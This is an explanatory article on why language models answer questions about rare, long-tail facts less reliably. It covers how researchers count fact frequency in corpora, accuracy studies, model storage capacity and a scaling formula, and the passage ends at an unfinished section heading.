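# How the reliability of language models falls on rare knowledge

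## What the long tail is and how rarity is counted

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it works through a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and at each point estimates which word comes next. Training then adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The model also learns facts this way. It predicts the last word of "The poet Dante was born in Florence" better if its weights make Florence more probable than other cities, and over billions or trillions of words, such adjustments store a great deal of factual information in the weights.

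How well a language model learns a fact depends on how often its training corpus repeats it. Models answer questions about well-documented people, places and events far more reliably than questions about things few people have written about, and their wrong answers tend to be as fluent as their right ones.

Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions about entities, the particular things that facts are about, such as people, genes, places or scientific papers. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) write each fact as a triple of subject, relationship and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). A template turns this triple into the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" A closed-book question comes with no documents to consult, so the model must answer from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its weights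 alone. The alternative is retrieval, in which a search system finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

If the model replies "Siena", that is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. If it replies "I don't know", it abstains. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

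A model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights store the fact. Researchers distinguish encoding, whether the weights store a fact, from recall, whether the model can produce it when asked in an ordinary way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sorts facts by whether a model recalls them directly or only with the help of thinking, the text the model generates before its final answer.

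### The shape of the distribution

Texts mention entities very unevenly. The pattern resembles one that the linguist George Zipf made famous for words, and it bears the name Zipf's law. Rank the items from the most to the least frequent, and the frequency f of the item at rank k is roughly

f(k) = C × k^(−a)

where C is the frequency of the top item and the exponent a sets how steeply the counts fall. Take a corpus that mentions its most popular entity a million times, and let a equal 1. The tenth entity then gets 100,000 mentions, the thousandth gets 1,000 and the hundred-thousandth gets ten. Of the million entities that appear at all, nine in ten appear ten times or fewer and about half appear only once, while the most popular tenth collect some 84% of all mentions.

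Measured exponents are often somewhat above 1. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law to 65,026 research concepts in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, and found an exponent of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.30). With that exponent, the thousandth entity in the example would get about 200 mentions instead of 1,000, and the hundred-thousandth would probably get none. The paper also found that the exponent varied over successive stretches of the ranking, from about 1 among broad fields to between 3 and 4 among niche topics, so mentions fall much faster among the most specialised subjects than the overall figure suggests.

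The head of the distribution is the few entities that a corpus mentions very often, and the long tail is the many that it mentions rarely. The extreme case is the singleton (some papers say "monofact"), a fact that appears exactly once in the pretraining corpus. The formula does not set a boundary between head and tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, found no single agreed definition of the long tail. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and separates rarity into linguistic (a dialect), cultural (a regional holiday), specialist (a rare disease) and temporal kinds (an event that happened after the corpus was complete, which has a count of zero however famous it later becomes).

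### Counting in an open corpus

The most direct way to find out how rare a fact is would be to count the documents that state it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, came close to this. A plain search for words would not do, since "Florence" is also a first name and Dante may appear as "Alighieri". They relied on entity linking, in which software reads a passage and attaches each name in it to one entry in a reference database. For the Dante question, the procedure runs like this:

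1. An entity linker goes through every document in the corpus and records, for each entity, which documents mention it.
2. The same linker processes the question together with all its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers becomes the answer entity, here Florence.
3. Among the entities in the question, the pipeline keeps the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity, here Dante.
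4. The pipeline counts the documents on both lists. If Dante's list held documents 12, 348 and 910, and Florence's held 348, 910 and 2,000, the count would be two.

Kandpal and colleagues ran the linker over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The method relies on an earlier finding that a text naming both the subject and object of a fact often states the fact too.

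A counted document doesn't always contain the answer, so they checked a sample by hand. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% had enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had only related information. For example, a page might name the architect of the Chrysler Building but omit the record the question asks about. The remaining 40% were not useful. If the sample is typical, a count of 30 "relevant documents" includes about ten that contain the answer.

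Two further choices affect the low end of the scale. Step 3 always picks the question entity with the highest overlap, which raises counts. The pipeline also drops every question with a count of zero. This is sensible because a zero probably reflects a linking error, but it means the method cannot describe facts that are truly absent from the corpus.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether counting documents that mention one entity, such as Dante or Florence, could replace counting those that mention both. Across all questions, each single count was correlated with the models' accuracy, as the pair count was. But among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, neither single count was related to accuracy. Popular entities appear alongside many others, so a single count usually tracks the pair count, but not when the fact is rare. For example, a corpus's many mentions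 of Florence don't teach a model that a forgotten painter was born there.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) later reached the same conclusion with finer tools. The study trained small models only on English Wikipedia, after annotating the text with the entities it mentions, directly or indirectly. In an article about a quarterback, for example, the software links "Buffalo" and "the team" to the Buffalo Bills, and a later "Buffalo" to the city in New York. The study then compared five predictors of the models' accuracy: the number of passages that mention both subject and answer, the number that mention each one separately, and the Wikipedia page views of each. The number of passages that mention both tracked accuracy best.

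Even a perfect pair count would miss the effect of which entity a question starts from, because the count is the same either way. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked models to confirm that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and then that Raul has a sibling named Diego. For pairs of equivalent statements like these, models more often confirmed the one that begins with the famous entity.

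He and colleagues counted how often entities appear in Dolma, an open 11-terabyte corpus on which the non-profit institute Ai2 trained its OLMo models. They judged automatic name recognition too imprecise or too slow for a corpus that size, so they built a compressed index of the text, searched it for every known name of each entity, and added up the hits. The counts formed a long tail, with about two-thirds of the entities appearing fewer than 1,000 times and only about 5% appearing more than 100,000 times.

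String matching can return passages about something else, though, as Gottesman and colleagues found on Wikipedia. When searches ignored capitalization and included every alias, precision fell to 27% as they returned more passages, while the team's entity-based search stayed above 97%. Aliases can be ambiguous, as with "City of Light", a recorded alias of Buffalo, New York. Matching only the full official name was 84% precise, but it misses every passage that uses another name. A rare entity's count may therefore include mentions of something else if it adds up all of the entity's aliases.

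### Stand-ins for a closed corpus

Most developers do not publish the corpora behind their models, so nobody outside can run these counts on them. Researchers then have two options.

One way to estimate rarity in a closed corpus is to count in an open corpus and assume that the closed one resembles it. Kandpal and colleagues offer some support for this assumption. They counted the relevant documents for the same TriviaQA questions in different corpora and compared the counts using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 among four corpora made largely of web text, and 0.87 to 0.91 between each of those and Wikipedia. This is close agreement for corpora that different teams assembled independently. But TriviaQA often asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant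 documents, and the pipeline had already dropped questions with none. These figures therefore don't show whether two corpora contain the same singletons.

The other option is a popularity proxy, a public count used in place of frequency in a corpus that outsiders can't search. Mallen and colleagues used the monthly Wikipedia page views of the subject. Page views are easy to look up, whereas linking entities across billions of words takes a lot of computation or produces noisy counts. Looking up page views also requires only the question, so a system can check them before it has an answer.

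Other researchers measure rarity differently. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks films by their number of votes on IMDb and computer scientists by their number of written works. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six measures, including page views, links from other entities and the length of the entity's page.

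Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence of how well page views track what a model has read. They indexed the complete 7.4-trillion-token corpus of the newer OLMo 3 models (a token is a word or a piece of one) and counted the names of 2,000 entities. To limit the alias problem, they first had a language model remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. The rank correlation between these counts and Wikipedia page views averaged 0.755 over five types of entity, but it fell to 0.10 among the rarest entities and was slightly negative for rare places.

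The sample exaggerates the contrast. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of 5,000 entities. Comparing two extremes raises the overall correlation, and any correlation shrinks within a narrow band. Still, the 200 most frequent entities are also a selected band, and the correlation for page views there was 0.41. Page views separate famous entities from obscure ones well enough, but they give very little indication of which of two obscure entities is more obscure.

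*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) estimates rarity from the model's own probabilities, a method that also works when the corpus is closed. It measures the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name and compares this with page views. The mean correlation was 0.70, with a range from 0.51 to 0.85. However, this probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a common name can be probable even when the person is unknown.

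Counts from Wikidata do worse. He and colleagues compared how often entities appear in Wikidata with how often their names appear in Dolma, with both counts on a logarithmic scale. The rank correlation was 0.255, and Pearson's correlation, which measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line, was 0.291. Stray alias matches in Dolma may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares the number of facts that point to an entity in a fact database, the entity's frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its page views. No two of these measures have a rank correlation above 0.351. The sports broadcaster ESPN, for example, had at least 15 facts pointing to it but occurred only once in the sampled text. A database contains what its editors and their software entered, which may not match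 what people write about.

For scientific topics, Smith and colleagues counted the scholarly works in OpenAlex whose title or abstract matches the topic. Their topics range from climate change, with about 1,200,000 works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. They acknowledge that they could not see any model's corpus and so had to assume a link between the number of works and the amount of training text. They also note that a topic with more papers has both more facts to learn and more repetition of each fact, and that a single count cannot separate the two. Publication measures have a similar problem with individual researchers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) systematically tested what models know about fellow researchers and found that two people with similar citation metrics could get entirely different responses from a model. Models reliably recognised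 researchers with broad impact but often failed to recognise those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

Li's own benchmark instead sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers according to which of six "landmark" models answer them correctly. The landmarks range from a model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not, and the other tiers follow the same pattern. Li drops the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark answers correctly and a larger one does not.

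The benchmark ranks questions by how difficult they are for models. Using it to show that models do badly on rare facts would be circular, because the upper tiers contain, by definition, questions that the smaller landmark models got wrong. The sixth tier, for example, consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, and Gemini models score up to 94% on it, against 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Li calls the Gemini result "inflated by construction" and leaves that family out of the main comparison. Ranking by difficulty is reasonable for the benchmark's purpose, which is to estimate the size of closed models, but it doesn't independently measure how rarely a fact occurs in text.

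Researchers also can't simply ask a model to write questions about rare things. When Li had GPT-5 produce candidates for the benchmark, about 82% landed in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Most questions in the harder tiers had to come from outside sources, such as Wikidata and records of published research.

### What "rare" refers to

The studies differ in the unit they count and in the cutoff they use for rarity, and these choices affect their results.

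| Study | What it counts | What falls in its rarest group |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents that name both the question entity and the answer entity | Fewer than 100 documents |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Wikipedia passages that mention both entities | 1 to 100 passages |
| He and colleagues | Occurrences of any of an entity's names in Dolma | Fewer than 1,000 occurrences |
| Mozafari and colleagues | Occurrences of an entity's names in the OLMo 3 corpus | The 200 least frequent of 5,000 entities per type |
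| Mallen and colleagues | Monthly Wikipedia page views of the subject | The 4,000 least viewed of about 14,000 questions |
| Smith and colleagues | Scholarly works on a topic | Topics with fewer than 50 works |
| Li | Which landmark models answer correctly | Questions that no landmark answers |

He and colleagues would class an entity whose name occurs 900 times in Dolma as rare, but Kandpal and colleagues would place a fact supported by 900 documents well outside their rare group. The questions that Mallen and colleagues class as least popular make up more than a quarter of their set. A drop in accuracy from common to rare facts is therefore meaningful within one study, which measures rarity the same way throughout, but the accuracy that two studies report for "rare" facts can differ because they measure rarity differently.

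Measures of rarity become unreliable for the rarest facts. If only one linked document in three contains the answer, as in the hand check of TriviaQA, then when a pair of entities shares a single document, that document usually doesn't contain the answer. Singletons, the rarest facts a model could have learned from its corpus, are therefore the hardest to identify in real text.

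## How accuracy falls as facts become rarer

Document counts are noisy for any single fact, but across thousands of questions, accuracy clearly rises with the count. Kandpal and colleagues measured this with BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. They gave each model four solved examples followed by a TriviaQA question, and counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. The largest model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents, meaning documents that name both the question entity and the answer entity, and more than 55% of questions with about 10,000.

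Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, doubling the number of documents adds about three points. Even at 10,000 documents, roughly two in five questions did not get a correct answer. The GPT-Neo models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a different corpus, showed the same rise. Both model families also showed it on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

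### Removing the documents

Rare facts may be harder for a model for some reason other than their frequency, which would also explain this correlation. To test whether frequency causes the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of C4, because questions about common facts can have tens of thousands of relevant documents each. They trained a second model on the rest and compared the two models on the affected questions.

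In the rare bands, both models did about equally badly. The first model had learned so little from the few documents available that removing them barely lowered accuracy. In the common bands, the second model did much worse than the first, which suggests that the first model's correct answers had come from the deleted documents.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Comparing only the affected questions does not correct for this, although a slight general loss can hardly explain a large drop that appears only in the common bands. The deletions were also very broad. Removing every page that names both Dante and Florence removes much other information about Dante, so some of the drop may come from losing background knowledge of the entities.

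In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to the training data. They started from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and chose facts that the model got right at a later checkpoint. They found the training documents between the two checkpoints that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and edited them so that the subject and object no longer appeared together. They then repeated that stretch of training and tested whether the model still picked, for example, "Paris" from a list to complete "The capital city of France is".

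The results supported the link between shared mentions and learning, but the documents found this way did not fully explain what the model knew. One likely reason is that matching documents by the names they contain misses some useful passages and includes some useless ones. Nadkarni and colleagues accept that shared mentions are only one of several causes.

Seeing a document once in training measurably improves a model's predictions of its wording. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents that OLMo 2 had not trained on to its training data, once each, and paired each with a document that was left out. The model's predictions improved more on the added document in 85.4% of 4,832 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The average difference was only 0.022 nats per token (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability), which makes each token about 2% more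 probable. A model with that much improvement is still very far from being able to answer a question about the document's contents.

### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder by measuring how accurately people answered them. They used a part of Natural Questions in which five people had answered each question with the relevant background text in front of them. In each frequency band, they scored one person's answers against those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

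People's accuracy fell as facts became more common, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest two reasons. Questions about rare entities tend to ask for one simple fact, and Wikipedia articles about rare entities are shorter, so the answer is easier to find. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when they were given the right paragraph with the question. Questions about rare facts are thus no harder to understand, and a model that fails on them lacks the fact.

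However, this comparison measures how hard it is to read an answer off a page, not how hard it is to produce one from memory. Some answers are easier to guess than others. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found that in standard multiple-choice tests the correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones. If models favor famous names, an obscure answer makes a question harder for them, separately from how often the corpus repeats the fact. The human control does not rule out this effect, but the retraining experiment partly does, because it compares the same questions with and without their documents in the training data.

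### Two early tests of the tail

Older question sets mostly asked about famous subjects. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models* to cover less famous ones as well. They sampled facts at random from Wikidata, in 16 types of relationship such as occupation, author and country. GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered 35% of the roughly 14,000 questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, it answered 19% correctly, which implies about 41% on the rest.

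Sun and colleagues divided the range differently in *Head-to-Tail*, a set of 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. They ranked entities by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The head contains the most popular entities, the torso the next most popular and the tail the rest. Of more than 7.5 million film and television titles on IMDb, 767 fell in the head and 99.94% in the tail. The researchers told each model to answer "unsure" when it lacked confidence.

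GPT-4 answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. It also answered a smaller share of questions wrongly in the tail (15.9%) than in the head (23.3%), because it declined to answer far more often. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 63% right in the head and 54% in the tail. Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, dropped from 16.2% correct in the head to 6.1% in the tail, while the share it answered wrongly rose from 30.3% to 38.6%.

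The decline was uneven across subjects. On films, GPT-4 scored 59.3% in the head, 55.0% in the torso and only 10.9% in the tail. On books, it scored slightly higher in the torso than in the head. Even on the most popular tenth of head questions, GPT-4 answered only 46.0% correctly.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work has found the same decline in newer models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 into three groups by the subject's monthly page views. The model correctly answered 5% of questions in the lowest group and 52% in the highest. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote particular academic papers. Across models and disciplines, false attributions were less common for papers with more citations.

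Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many checkpoints during training. For each fact in each language, they counted the documents in the model's training corpus that contain both the subject and the object. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 41 billion tokens, 0.95 after about 125 billion, and 0.93 at the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion.

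The correlation of 0.93 describes the share of facts that the model recalls at a given frequency, which averages away the differences between individual facts. It doesn't show that frequency determines whether a model can answer a particular question. In PopQA, the correlation between the page views of a question's subject and whether the model answered that question correctly was roughly 0.4 for the model where it was highest.

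Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. For each language, they looked for the best cutoff in document count, predicting that the model would recall facts at or above it and not those below. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and its predictions were right for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. In Spanish, the best cutoff gave correct predictions for only 60% of facts.

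In Arabic the cutoff was 3,485 documents, and nearly all of the rule's errors were the 209 facts below it that the model still answered correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer, meaning that the model learned the fact from English text and could produce it in the other language. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more alike for rare facts it got right than for rare facts it got wrong. The correct answers on rare facts are concentrated in relationships with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on, so some may be lucky guesses.

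Transfer between languages also means that a fact can be rare in one language but common in the training data as a whole. If the English part of the corpus repeats a fact thousands of times, counting only the Arabic documents underestimates how much the model had to learn from.

### Which entity comes first

He and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a question names the famous entity first, using relationships that hold in both directions, such as marriage. They chose pairs in which one name occurs at least 100,000 times in the Dolma corpus and the other no more than about 1,000 times, and asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to confirm each fact in both directions. For comparison, they also tested pairs in which both names are frequent. The figures below are the percentages of true facts that the model confirmed when they were phrased as questions.

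| Relationship | Famous entity first, rare one second | Rare entity first, famous one second | Both famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin towns | 17.6 | 11.0 | 23.1 |
| Spouses | 70.9 | 45.0 | 66.6 |
| Siblings | 78.6 | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| Shared border | 14.7 | 14.1 | 67.4 |

For spouses, the share of facts the model confirmed was 26 points lower when the question began with the less famous partner. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common. It was 9 points when that name occurred between 10,000 and 100,000 times, and it disappeared when both names were frequent. For shared borders, there was no significant gap among the rarest pairs. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers have not published their corpora, showed a similar asymmetry.

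He and colleagues suggest that text more often names famous entities first, as the subject of a sentence. A model that learns by predicting the next word therefore gets more practice predicting the obscure name from the famous one than the reverse. They did not test this explanation directly. The test also used only true statements, so it cannot distinguish better knowledge of the fact from a tendency to answer "yes" when a question opens with a familiar name.

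The asymmetry matters because questions about obscure things usually start from the obscure entity. A reader who comes across Raul Maradona's name and wants to know who his relatives are is asking in the harder direction.

### Facts with more than one documented version

Most tests accept a single answer, but sources often disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 closed-book questions, each with at least two documented answers. One is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as either 26 or 27 August 1910. To find such questions, they started from web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from a pretraining corpus and used language models to find pages that contradicted each other. They kept a question only if independent sources supported every answer and human reviewers approved it. They then told each model to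 give all the versions it could recall.

Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of questions, some but not all to 45.3%, and none to 2.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well.

The failure rate of 2.4% is weak evidence of how well the strongest models handle facts about obscure entities. A low-quality page can state a common fact, and many of these questions concern famous subjects, such as the death of Marilyn Monroe or the death toll of the 1918 influenza. Requiring support from independent, authoritative sources also favours facts that other pages repeat. The results do show how repetition affects competing versions of one fact.

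Pan and colleagues counted how many other documents in an open corpus supported each version, then estimated how the outcome changed as one count rose and the other stayed fixed. When support for the more common version rose by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, outright failures fell by 10.2 percentage points and partial answers rose by 14.2. The same increase for the less common version raised complete answers by 15.1 points and left failures almost unchanged. This suggests that documents repeating the common version help a model give some answer, but only documents giving the less common version help it mention the disagreement. These are associations, however, and the corpus may differ from those used to train the tested models.

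Even when Pan and colleagues took the best response to each question from all 32 models, 18.8% of questions lacked a complete answer. For instance, no model gave both 1975 and 1978 as reported years for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints, fossil tracks of early human relatives in Tanzania.

### What frequency does not explain

Accuracy depends on the kind of fact as well as its frequency. When both entities were famous (the last column of the table above), the model confirmed 78.0% of sibling pairs but only 23.1% of twin towns. Two large cities may each appear in a corpus hundreds of thousands of times while very few pages record that they are twinned. Wording also has an effect. When He and colleagues presented the same twin-town facts as statements to judge true or false, the model confirmed 45.0% of them.

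Mallen and colleagues found large differences between relationships in PopQA too. Popularity was most closely related to accuracy for relationships such as author and director, which have many possible answers that are hard to guess from the title of a book or film. For country and sport, accuracy was high and had little to do with popularity. A model can often guess a person's country from their name, and it can get some colour questions right by always answering "red". Because a correct answer about a rare subject may not depend on a stored fact, accuracy can overstate how much a model knows about rare subjects.

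The popularity of a relationship predicts little about accuracy. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 scored 42.9% on questions about common relationships and 36.8% on questions about rare ones, while ChatGPT did slightly better on the rare ones. Subject area made more difference in the questions that Pan and colleagues collected. Averaged over the 32 models, the share of complete answers ranged from 38.7% for people, organisations and events to 6.2% for consumer products, where questions often concern prices.

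Models also make mistakes about popular subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 48% of Llama 3's answers about subjects in the highest page-view group were wrong. One type of hallucination became more common with popularity, rising from 1% of answers in the lowest group to 14% in the highest. When Llama 3 made this type of error, its internal representation of the subject was about as strong as when it answered correctly. Models have more associations with well-known subjects, and some of these lead to wrong answers.

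Finally, models can confuse things that share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entities on average, and asked models to write biographies for them. The models combined facts about different people, so a biography could be false even if each statement in it was true of someone with that name. This can happen even when a name appears often, because most of the mentions may refer to a more famous namesake.

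*Head-to-Tail* reports an error of the same form. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose better-known novel of the same title came out in 2001. The correct answer is the thriller writer Stuart Woods. The question included the year to tell such books apart.

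## What a larger model gains on rare facts

A model's size also affects what it knows. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested models of several sizes and architectures trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on facts that the text repeats often, but they differed notably on rare facts. Size can matter for common facts too when the smaller model is very small. Kandpal and colleagues found that the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version on TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

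### How much a parameter can store

A model doesn't need to store what it can work out. Once it has learned to multiply, it can calculate 2 to the power of 100 without having memorised the result. But it can't work out the year a small museum opened, so its weights have to store the year. Li calls such facts incompressible, although a model can save some space on them, for example by assuming that the museum opened within a span of about 500 years. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and nine answers can separate 512 possibilities.) An obscure museum's founding year takes up about as much space as a famous one's.

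Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of fact a model can hold. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not the Li who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) They invented people and drew each person's attributes at random, so that a model could not infer one from another. The number of possible values sets the number of bits each attribute takes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
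|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

Each person therefore takes about 48 bits, plus a few to record which names are in use. Allen-Zhu and Li turned these attributes into short biographies, trained models of many sizes on them from scratch, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum information its weights must contain. With enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of the model's size or shape. At that rate, one person takes about 24 parameters, and the 20 million people in their largest dataset take about 480 million.

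In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used a different method and got a higher figure. They trained models on strings of random symbols, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a string only if it has memorised it. The better the model predicts a string, the fewer extra bits are needed to write it down, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored across all of them rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

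Estimates usually range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the figure depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to models that memorise random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The two main estimates also need not agree, because reciting a random string is a different task from answering a question about a person.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store very little of what it reads. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. That is still a lot of room for facts alone. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than enough to hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

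Allen-Zhu and Li found that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but only when training repeats each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. They then mixed in worthless text, with seven tokens of it for every useful one. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start cut the 20-fold loss to about twofold. Most rare facts appear far fewer than 100 times, so a model is unlikely to store as many of them as its parameter count would allow.

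### A forecast from 2023

Kandpal and colleagues were among the first to ask how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for). When extended, the line reached human accuracy at more than 10^18 (one quintillion) parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure as an example, 10^15 (one quadrillion).

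The target was demanding because it came from people who had the relevant text in front of them. The extrapolation also covers almost seven tenfold increases in model size, so its result is very sensitive to the slope. If the line were a third steeper, the required size would be about 50 times smaller.

### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, looked up each reference in catalogues and compared the title, identifier, authors, year and venue. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradicted details lowered it. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic. The reference's quality, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two scores.

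They fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex. The S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0.

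Smith and colleagues don't state the unit of P, but the formula gives sensible results only if P is in billions of parameters. For a topic with 30,000 works, it then predicts a quality of 0.67 for a model with 405 billion parameters. The two versions of Llama 3.1 at that size averaged 0.64 and 0.70. If P counted single parameters, the formula would predict more than 0.999 even for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.08.

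The formula gives these predictions:

| Model size | 32 works | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

A model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with roughly 220,000 works, while a model with 405 billion reaches it on topics with about 800. Doubling a model's size has about the same effect as a ninefold increase in the number of works on the topic.

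Size and number of works together account for 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone accounts for 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences in how developers train their models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 version of the same size scored 0.05. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of better training data in larger or newer models. It covers only one kind of fact, in English, and each model chose which references to list. A high score therefore shows that a model can recall some real works on a topic, probably the best-known ones, but not that it would recognise an arbitrary paper.

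#### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues chose this formula because of a theory about how networks store information. In this theory, a model represents each concept as a direction in a space. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others as interference. In a space with N usable dimensions, two typical directions overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the dimensions halves the overlap.

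In this account, a concept's signal is stronger the more often the concept appears in training, and the model recalls the concept if its signal is stronger than the interference. A larger model has less interference, so it can recall concepts with weaker signals. Because concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, each tenfold increase in model size should multiply the number of concepts the model can recall by a constant. That constant is about 2.5 if the usable dimensions grow in proportion to the number of parameters and the signal grows in proportion to frequency. It is about 1.5 if the usable dimensions grow only as fast as the width of the model's layers.

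The theory motivates the formula but doesn't prove it. The data aren't enough to test the theory's assumptions separately, and Smith and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve partly because it conveniently keeps quality between 0 and 1.

#### From invented references to obscure ones

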